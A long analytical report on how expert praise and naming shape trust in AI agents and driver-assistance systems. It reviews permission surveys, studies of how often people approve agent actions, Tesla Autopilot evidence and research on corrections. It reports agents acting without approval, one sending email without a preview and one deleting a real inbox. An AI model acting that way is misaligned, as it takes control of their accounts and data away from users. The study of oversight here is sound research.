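Earlier experiments tested what people expect of a sham AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some people that a system would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but everyone got the same puzzles.

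In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 255 people, those who heard that the system would respond to their mistakes expected to do better than those who expected no help. A more elaborate story, in which an AI judged people's stress through their webcams, had no statistically significant effect. After the puzzles, people's opinions of their own performance fell by about the same amount in each group, so the difference remained. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI, and thought they had done better with it. Neither experiment found a significant difference in errors.

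In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower people's expectations of an AI. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and told them that an AI would adjust the pace during half of the test. Some participants read that the system was reliable and had improved people's performance. Others read that it was "unreliable" and "risky", and had made people perform worse. The two groups' expectations did not differ detectably. Participants' estimates of their scores, before and after the task, averaged about 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off.

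A follow-up experiment suggests that many people who expected AI to help despite reading a negative description of it had not taken in what they read. Kloft and colleagues gave the description to 90 people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The others expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who had to understand the description expected about three more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, though they still expected to do slightly better overall. People who volunteer for an AI study may also assume that a system is useful because it is being tested.

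Readers may not absorb a warning placed at the end of an enthusiastic post. Even if they do, it may not change how they act.

### Do people rely on the system more?

In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the closest thing to a measure of reliance is how much of the model's wording people submitted. For the funny phrases, similarity to the model's text averaged 0.32 in the overstated group and 0.17 in the understated group, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

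On that task, people who had read an overstated description also sent more, shorter messages and left less time between them. They tended to give orders, whereas people who had read an understated description more often treated the work as a collaboration. The differences were small or inconsistent on the other two tasks. The phrase task always came last, so the effect could have come from its open-ended nature or from the time people had already spent with the model.

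Some of the difference may also have come from the models. A person with a weak model might send a string of short demands because its answers keep being bad, whatever they had read beforehand. The overstated group had more weak models, so a simple comparison between the groups can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of what people read.

The descriptions did not significantly change the quality of the finished work, but the strength of the model did. Morabito and colleagues note that the model produces most of the output in this kind of collaboration, however the user behaves. They contrast this with tasks where a person must accept or reject a system's advice, and misplaced trust leads directly to a wrong answer. Approving an agent's actions is more like taking advice, because if the agent asks to delete a folder, the result depends on whether the user says yes.

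### Do people take more risks?

Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, tested risk-taking with a card game. They recruited 30 people but could analyse results from only 27. Each participant wore a cap that recorded brain activity. For half of the game, the researchers said that an AI was using these signals to play inaudible sounds that would sharpen the player's thinking, although no sounds were played.

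Each round used 27 cards. One or three of them lost points, and the rest won points. Players saw the cards face up for a second, then the computer turned them over and shuffled them too fast to follow. Players could keep turning over cards to win more points, but each extra card raised the risk of losing points. The number of cards they turned over measured their risk-taking.

Players thought they would score about 480 points with the aid and 347 without it, but telling them that the aid was on had no clear effect on how many cards they turned over. However, the more points a player expected to gain from the aid, the more cards that player tended to turn over when it was supposedly on. This effect was small, about 0.15 on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

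The result is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that anticipating augmentation "increases risk-taking behavior". The researchers randomised the order in which players had the sham aid, but not how much each player expected from it. People who believe in a strange new device might differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they play. With only 27 players, a few unusual people could also change the result.

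Still, the pattern makes sense and need not involve recklessness. Take a round with one losing card worth minus 250 points and 26 winning cards worth 30 points each. A player choosing blindly does best on average by stopping after 18 cards, because the chance that the next card loses is then one in nine, slightly too high to justify turning it over. A player who wrongly believes that the aid halves that chance takes a sensible risk, given that belief, by going on to 23. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes that an agent can recognise every malicious email has a good reason to let it read their inbox unsupervised.

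Kloft and colleagues used the same sham-AI approach with more people but did not measure risk-taking, so their study can't confirm the card game result. Participants were slightly faster and more accurate when they thought the AI was on. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they were also a little more cautious about committing to an answer, which would count against the idea that high expectations make people less careful. The three sham-AI studies are not fully independent, since Kosch and Welsch worked on all of them.

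### Which permissions do people grant?

None of the experiments so far put anybody's files or accounts at risk. The best evidence on how people act when they are at risk comes from those who already use agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

| Response | Share of the 107 |
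|---|---|
| More comfortable granting read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to grant access with a clear limit on its scope | 81% |
| More likely to grant access if they trust the tool or vendor, from experience or reputation | 57% |
| Less likely to let an agent delete files | 69% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
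| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 59% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56% |

These answers suggest that practitioners pay more attention to what an agent could do than to who made it. But the answers are self-reported, and the respondents work with software for a living. Other users can be less careful, as Casey Newton was when he connected OpenClaw to his email almost at once.

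Care also varies with circumstances, so people can become less careful with an agent without thinking more highly of it. About 48 per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. A third would skip reading the work and just test whether it ran if they had three hours to deliver it.

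### What students regretted delegating

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students who had never used OpenClaw use it for five everyday tasks. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account, so the students' own data was safe.

In one job, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. On five-point scales, students gave this job the lowest trust rating, 3.10, and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first, 4.65. For the other four jobs, trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 and the wish for approval between 2.40 and 2.85. One of those four was choosing the right version of a final assignment to hand in. The researchers considered it the most serious of the five jobs, but the agent only recommended a version, which the student could check.

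Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to mean being sorry that an agent acted without approval, even when it did the job well. All 20 students in their study said the missing confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

Whether the agent went beyond its instructions is debatable. One student admitted telling it to send the email but thought it should still have waited for a review. The email also got the lowest success score, 3.70, so the students may have trusted the agent less partly because the email wasn't very good.

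The students thought highly of OpenClaw but still wanted control over it. They strongly agreed that it had potential for ordinary users (4.70 out of 5), and almost as strongly that they would want to approve important actions (4.60). However, they gave these answers after the agent had sent an email without letting them check it first. Someone who has only read praise for an agent may not yet know which actions they would want to approve.

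### How approval habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions.

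Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops, and users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

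Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91 per cent of turns still ran uninterrupted. A turn may also contain more unreviewed actions when automatic approval is on, so there is more to interrupt. The data can't show that experience changed anyone's habits, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue and may have been more trusting from the start.

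Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a more worrying figure: users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when asked about something they care about.

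The company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review the prompts badly, because it was using these results to promote an automated check that replaces them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to worry about damage. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, no one told the testers that the agent was especially good, so repetition is a more likely explanation for the falling refusal rate than rising expectations.

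Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that giving people more say over the rules doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

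The group that set its own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed everything. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent made a request. Choosing "ask" protects users only if they are willing to refuse, and these users tended to say yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, users had personally approved 133. Some may have thought the extra actions were useful, and nothing real was at stake.

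In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users on these plans now make fewer small decisions, and their initial choice of what to connect to the agent matters more. They often make that choice before they have much experience with it, which is probably when other people's opinions influence them most.

### Earned and borrowed trust

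People can trust an agent because it has worked well for them or because somebody they respect speaks well of it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57 per cent of practitioners said they grant access more readily to tools they trust, but they could have meant either kind of trust because the question combined "experience or reputation". In the interviews, two people said that experience with particular agents or models made them more willing to grant permissions, and another mentioned the vendor's reputation.

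In Claude Code's usage figures, the rise in automatic approval looks like earned trust, at least in part. But new users already approved everything automatically in about a fifth of sessions, when they had little experience with that agent. Some had presumably used other agents or were impatient. Others may have relied on what they had heard.

Safety depends on whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is on the specific task. Trust earned through use can be miscalibrated, as when Summer Yue's agent deleted email from her real inbox after handling a small test inbox well for weeks. Trust based on someone else's recommendation can be well calibrated if that person has tested the agent on similar work and more thoroughly than the user could.

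Trusting an agent because other people praise it can mislead people, though, because praise tends to cover the whole agent rather than specific tasks. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study trusted OpenClaw more for some tasks than others, and had good reason to, since finding a date in a folder doesn't show that an agent should send email without a preview. People can notice that difference by using an agent themselves, but not by reading a post that calls it incredible.

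### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see expert praise and then recorded which permissions they gave an agent. Morabito and colleagues randomised the descriptions people saw, but measured ratings and work on harmless tasks. Yan recorded permission decisions, but the experiment varied how people made them. Car researchers have come closer by testing whether the name of a driver-assistance system affects how drivers behave, though they varied a product name rather than an expert's opinion.

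Combining the two designs would be fairly simple. Before setting an agent's permissions, one group of participants could read a respected researcher's enthusiastic post about it, a second could read a neutral description of the same features, and a third could read the enthusiastic post with an added sentence saying that the researcher had run the agent on an isolated machine. The experimenters would then record which accounts people connected and which dangerous requests they refused.

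Such an experiment would need many more people than the card game had. Suppose 30 per cent of people would normally give an agent access to their email, and praise raised this to 40 per cent. A researcher would need about 360 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Even a large experiment of this kind would miss one way that praise can lead to careless use, because it would give everyone the agent. In real life, praise also affects who installs it. If an enthusiastic post attracts people who know less about choosing permissions, the average user could become less careful even if the post made no individual reader less careful.

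## Did the name “Autopilot” make drivers less attentive?

Partial driving automation steers a car, holds its speed and brakes for traffic ahead, but the driver must always watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale that ends at Level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere. Tesla named its version Autopilot, and critics have long argued that the name leads drivers to overestimate the system and pay too little attention to the road.

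An Autopilot driver, like the owner of an AI agent, supervises a machine that usually works. Researchers have given people different descriptions of the same driving system and then watched them use it in real traffic. No comparable experiment exists for AI agents.

### What Tesla promised and what it required

Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla also sold a more advanced package as "Full Self-Driving", although drivers had to supervise that too. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* describes marketing on Tesla's website from May 2021 that at one point advertised a system designed to make short and long trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, according to IT之家's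 *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

Tesla told drivers in its owner's manuals to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention and be ready to take over. The car checked for hands on the wheel, and drivers who ignored its alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), noted these precautions when it closed an early investigation in 2017 without identifying a defect trend.

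Tesla could therefore say that it had told every driver the rules. But a driver can know the rules and still overestimate the car.

### One car, two descriptions

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, recruited 90 drivers who had never used partial automation. They all drove the same Cadillac, which had a system called Super Cruise, with its logos covered. Half the drivers learned about the system as "AutonoDrive" and half as "DriveAssist", through a booklet, a video or an on-road demonstration.

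The AutonoDrive materials called the system "self-driving" and showed a smiling driver with hands behind their head, while the DriveAssist materials called it driver assistance and showed hands resting near the wheel. Both versions covered the system's limits and the driver's duty to pay attention, but the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limits quickly and flatly.

Each person answered questions, drove about 31 miles on a motorway near Washington with a researcher beside them, and then answered many of the same questions again. After the training, 88 of the 90 correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The two groups still had quite different ideas of what the car could do:

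| Answer | DriveAssist, before driving | AutonoDrive, before driving | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would avoid a car moving into the lane from alongside | 4% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| It would avoid hitting a slower motorcycle ahead | 53% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| It would slow down for a tight curve | 27% | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| More willing to make a hands-free call with it on | 36% | 62% | 49% | 78% |
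| More willing to use a handheld phone with it on | 13% | 45% | 22% | 45% |
| More willing to eat with it on | 27% | 65% | 40% | 73% |

All six differences were statistically significant before the drive. Afterwards, the groups still differed significantly on the car alongside and on all three distractions. The belief about the car alongside is particularly dangerous because the system detected only vehicles in front.

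The groups' answers about the motorcycle and the curve moved closer together mainly because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident. A pleasant half-hour on a quiet road seems to have persuaded people that the car could handle situations they had not met. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment with language models, by contrast, the gap narrowed partly because people who had read an overstated description lowered their ratings.

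Singer and Jenness compare this with earlier research on cruise control that adjusts to traffic. In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, people who had received an overstated description lost trust over three drives and ended up trusting the system least. In a later study, 15 people drove the same real route ten times and tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced. So experience may correct an inflated description only when users see the system fail.

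### Did the AutonoDrive drivers pay less attention?

The AutonoDrive group kept both hands off the wheel for 88 per cent of the time analysed, compared with 77 per cent for the DriveAssist group. They also kept their feet away from the pedals for 70 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent. These differences suggest greater confidence, but not necessarily less attention. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road. The researchers did not compare how long the two groups looked away.

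The best test of attention came near the halfway point, when the system gave back control with only a beep and a flashing red light as warning. Among the 76 drivers whose responses the researchers could time, 23 per cent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6 per cent of the DriveAssist group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is a difference of only six or seven people. A statistical test using a four-second cut-off found no significant effect of the description (p = 0.22). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety funded the study, and its fact sheet (2020) presents the slower responses as a finding without mentioning this test.

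Even these response times are hard to interpret. The researcher often told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some drivers may have waited because they expected the expert beside them to speak up.

The on-road demonstration had a clearer effect. Drivers who had received it were the least likely to respond within four seconds, a statistically significant difference. In the AutonoDrive version, the researcher dramatically lifted both hands from the wheel and personally vouched for the system's reliability, which was the closest the experiment came to an expert's endorsement. People who saw this version kept their hands off the wheel more at the start of their own drive than any of the DriveAssist groups did, but there were only 15 of them. Watching an expert use a system without trouble may also encourage people to relax, whether or not the expert praises it.

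The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the wording, pictures and tone of voice changed with it. The two versions may also have given slightly different information. In the passages that Singer and Jenness print side by side, only the DriveAssist text told people not to use a handheld device. That could explain some of the difference in willingness to use a phone, but not in willingness to eat. Calling a Level 2 system "self-driving" also seems misleading, although the researchers maintain that neither version contained false information.

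After the drive, 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group said their system's name made it sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 per cent of the DriveAssist group. As a group, the AutonoDrive drivers still overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist drivers did.

Stronger evidence about attention comes from a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, which Singer and Jenness also describe. People who read an introduction meant to raise their trust spent more time looking at another task than people whose introduction was meant to lower it. They also responded more slowly when they urgently needed to take over, and crashed more often. But the study simulated a Level 3 car, whose driver does not have to watch the road continuously, and it varied the whole introduction rather than just the system's name. The study therefore supports the idea that praise can reduce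 attention, but doesn't show that the word "Autopilot" did.

### What drivers think the names allow

Surveys can isolate the effect of a name more easily, but only its effect on what people say. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five product names, chosen at random, without saying which company used them. Drivers were more likely to think each behaviour in the survey was safe with Autopilot than with any other name. According to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

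Autopilot was already famous, so some people may have been reacting to news about Tesla as well as to the name. Few of them had much experience with such systems. Other names can also mislead people. Autocar Pro's *Automated driving systems struggle in the real world, says AAA study* reports that about 40 per cent of Americans surveyed expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves.

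Survey results complicate the case against the name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes the institute's survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

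Super Cruise ranked above Autopilot, so the name was probably not the main influence. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. The two systems' owners also differed in age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners under 35. A system's features and the way advertisements show people using it may affect drivers at least as much as its name.

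Drivers may also become less careful as they get used to the car. In a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers did more secondary tasks as they grew familiar with the research vehicles, whether or not the automation was on. Over time they also felt more comfortable using the automation without watching it closely.

### What the crashes show

The most detailed federal evidence is NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to be in use. The agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to its concerns. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of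 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them, it would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten or more. For 135 incidents, investigators could also tell how the driver responded. In 82 per cent of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

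This is good evidence that many of the drivers who crashed were not watching properly. It does not show how common inattention was among all Autopilot drivers, because the data exclude drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash.

NHTSA objected to the name, writing that "Autopilot" suggests "drivers not being in control", whereas rival companies mostly used words such as "assist". But it mainly criticized the design, because Autopilot was easy to switch on and could do a lot, yet did little to check that drivers were paying attention. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off Autosteer when a driver overcame the resistance, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

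Crash data can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of this design, because no group of identical Teslas had the same system under a different name. Comparing Autopilot with rival systems wouldn't isolate the name's effect either, because the monitoring, cars, roads and drivers also differ.

The crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla mostly learned of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied on customers to report crashes. Tesla might therefore hear of more crashes than its rivals and still miss many of its own, so NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates. The crash rates that Tesla publishes, with and without Autopilot, usually count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, so they can't show whether the name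 made drivers less attentive either.

### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings. The remedy was a software update that kept the Autopilot name but made alerts more prominent, added checks and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

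NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) says 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 per cent of the recalled cars, had received the update by January 2026. It is less clear whether the update made drivers more attentive. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars by spring 2024. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The crash count can't show whether the update reduced risk, since nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without it.

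### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They were beside a parked car and had no part in McGee's decision to rely on Autopilot.

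In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla. The company was ordered to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

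Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending that summer. The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports the appeal, points out in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, partly because they think such large punitive damages will discourage useful innovation.

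The verdict doesn't show that the name distracted McGee, because the jury considered the system's design as well as its marketing. Drivers who have never heard of Autopilot also reach for dropped phones.

Another case might have tested the effect of the marketing more directly. In 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine blocking a lane in California. His family argued that the name “Autopilot” and Musk's statements had misled consumers. In May 2025 the judge called the name misleading and allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. IT之家 reports that Tesla reached a confidential settlement in September 2026, before a jury heard the case.

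In a separate case about "Full Self-Driving", Tesla argues that nothing shows that every buyer in the group suing it had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Similarly, researchers don't know which OpenClaw users had read Karpathy's posts about Moltbook. But almost every Tesla owner would have seen the name Autopilot, because it was part of the product.

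### California and the end of the name

In December 2025, a California administrative judge found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge said this use followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name.

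On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) adds that Tesla had already changed how it used "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that drivers must supervise. Regulators can act against misleading advertising without proving that it made anyone drive less carefully, so California's finding doesn't establish whether the name "Autopilot" made drivers less attentive.

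Nobody seems to have published data showing that the new wording changed how people drive. Comparing drivers before and after February 2026 wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the product changed at about the same time. Ground News reports that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in January and removed Autosteer from new vehicles. Existing owners had also had years to form opinions and habits. A better test would randomly assign different names to the same software in similar cars, then use the cabin cameras to measure how long drivers looked away from the road.

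### Did the fine print make up for the name?

Tesla's strongest defence is that it repeatedly told drivers to pay attention. The comparison with aircraft also helps its case, because pilots still supervise an autopilot. But most drivers may know only that an autopilot flies the plane.

The AutonoDrive experiment suggests that warnings can teach drivers a rule without helping them understand why it matters. Nearly everyone knew they had to watch the road. Yet 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group expected before driving that the car would avoid a vehicle moving over from beside it, and most were more willing to eat with the system on. Drivers who believe the car will handle an emergency may see watching the road as a formality.

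Prominent warnings did help. The DriveAssist group received much the same facts with more emphasis and made fewer mistakes about the system. Some of that benefit faded after a single drive, which suggests that even a clear initial warning may need reminders or controls as well.

The name "Autopilot" probably made some drivers less attentive, because it raises people's expectations and high expectations seem to reduce attention in at least some settings. But no study has measured how much the name itself changed behaviour on the road. The name could easily have mattered less than weak monitoring and months of driving without an accident.

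### What carries over to AI agents

Someone who installs an agent may likewise know that they should check its work and still think it can recognise a malicious email. A warning such as "always supervise your agent" would not correct that mistake. Explaining which attacks the agent can miss, and what could happen if it does, would probably help more. A period without problems can mislead agent users too, as it did Summer Yue.

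A driver may have only seconds to react, and a car travelling at 70 miles an hour can't wait for approval, but an AI agent often can. Its owner can also prevent some failures in advance, for example by letting it read email but not delete it. Brief enthusiasm during installation could therefore do lasting harm if it leads someone to grant an agent access that they never review.

Tesla was selling the product it praised, and buyers may discount a seller's claims. They might give more weight to a post by an independent expert praising a product. But they would usually see that post only a few times, while a Tesla owner encountered the name "Autopilot" for years, so it is unclear which would have more influence.

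Tesla could also correct its product, and its software update reached nearly every recalled car. Regulators could press the company to change its marketing. Karpathy, as an outside expert, could warn people about OpenClaw but couldn't change the settings on their computers. The project's developers could release fixes, but many of the exposed agents that Techzine described were still running old versions.

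As with agents, some of the risk of Autopilot fell on people who had not agreed to test it, such as Benavides and Angulo. An agent leaking someone's message usually does far less harm than a car crash, but the harm is easier to miss. Police and regulators record many crashes, while people may never find out that an agent leaked their messages.

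## What happens when experts take back their praise?

Here, a retraction is an expert's public withdrawal of an earlier judgement, and a qualification is a withdrawal of only part of it. Karpathy, for example, qualified his praise of Moltbook when he advised people the same day not to run OpenClaw.

By the time an expert changes their mind, some people may have installed the agent, connected their email and stopped following the discussion. Nobody seems to have tested how a retraction affects people who use AI agents. The closest evidence comes from experiments on corrected claims and from medical cases in which experts changed advice that many people could have followed.

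### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

In a typical experiment, people read a news report that blames a fire on arson, and later read that arson was not the cause. When researchers ask what the authorities should do next, many people, including some who remember the correction, still answer as though somebody started the fire deliberately. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

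People remember both the claim and the correction, and the claim can come to mind without the correction, particularly if they have heard the claim many times. A bare denial also leaves the fire unexplained, so people fall back on the only cause they know. Corrections work better when they offer another explanation, such as faulty wiring.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that claims kept only a little of their influence after being corrected. The correlation was –0.05, where zero would mean no influence remained, and it only just reached statistical significance. Corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly or when time had passed before the correction. Praise from a respected expert often meets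 all three conditions. But corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, so an expert who takes back praise may undo its effect better than a critic could.

Other estimates of how much belief remains after a correction are larger. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their earlier finding that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from averaging how far corrections reduced belief with how much belief remained. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Averaging the 5 pounds lost with the 5 not lost, counted as a negative, gives zero, even though the diet partly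 worked.

When Simmons separated the two measures, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, but belief was still 0.39 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the claim. If beliefs follow a bell curve, this means about 65 per cent of people who saw both the claim and the correction believed the claim more than the average person who saw neither.

Simmons advises against relying on either number, because the studies differed so much. Chan and Albarracin also suspect that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail, which would make corrections look more effective than they are. The evidence still suggests that a correction usually reduces the original claim's effect on people's beliefs without eliminating it.

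Praise may be easier to undo than alarm. In an experiment reported in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections cancelled the effect of positive misinformation but not of negative misinformation. The corrections were about equally powerful in both cases, but the negative misinformation had changed people's attitudes more to begin with.

Most of these experiments use claims that are plainly false, but an expert's praise is usually an opinion, and often a reasonable one. A reader can accept a later security warning, still think the agent is remarkable and keep running it, because the warning doesn't contradict the praise that attracted them.

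### Fewer people may hear the correction

A correction can't influence people who never see it. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined coverage of research linking diseases to possible causes such as genes or diet. Newspapers published 234 articles about 35 early findings that later research failed to confirm. Only four articles told readers that a new study had refuted an early finding.

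In *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021) found a similar gap for retracted papers. Of 168 retracted papers that had attracted substantial attention in the news and on social media, 156 got more attention than their retraction notices. Across all 3,097 papers in the study, originals and notices got about the same attention. Selecting popular papers makes some gap almost inevitable, since few notices could match them. But celebrated endorsements are popular too, so the 168 papers are probably the better comparison.

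Attention after a retraction can spread the original claim. After a journal withdrew a paper on branding school lunches, people posted 743 tweets that did not criticise it, and all but one repeated the same sentence about stickers making children choose fruit over biscuits.

How many people see a retraction can matter more than how well it persuades them. Suppose 1,000 people see an expert's praise, 300 of them see the retraction, and the retraction halves the effect of the praise on those 300. Then 85 per cent of the total effect remains. Other users could pass the retraction on, but *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) reports that brief corrections from ordinary social media users have small effects, and that adding a link to a fact check is unlikely to help much.

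### How doctors came to recommend hormone therapy

Occasionally a reversal gets enormous attention, as happened with menopausal hormone therapy. The treatment replaces some of the oestrogen that the ovaries stop making at menopause. Women who still have a womb usually take a second hormone, a progestogen, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb's lining.

*Brazilian Guideline on Menopausal Cardiovascular Health* (2024) reports that US prescriptions for menopausal hormones rose from 16 million in 1966 to 90 million in 1999. Doctors prescribed the hormones to treat symptoms such as hot flushes and to prevent heart disease and other illnesses of old age.

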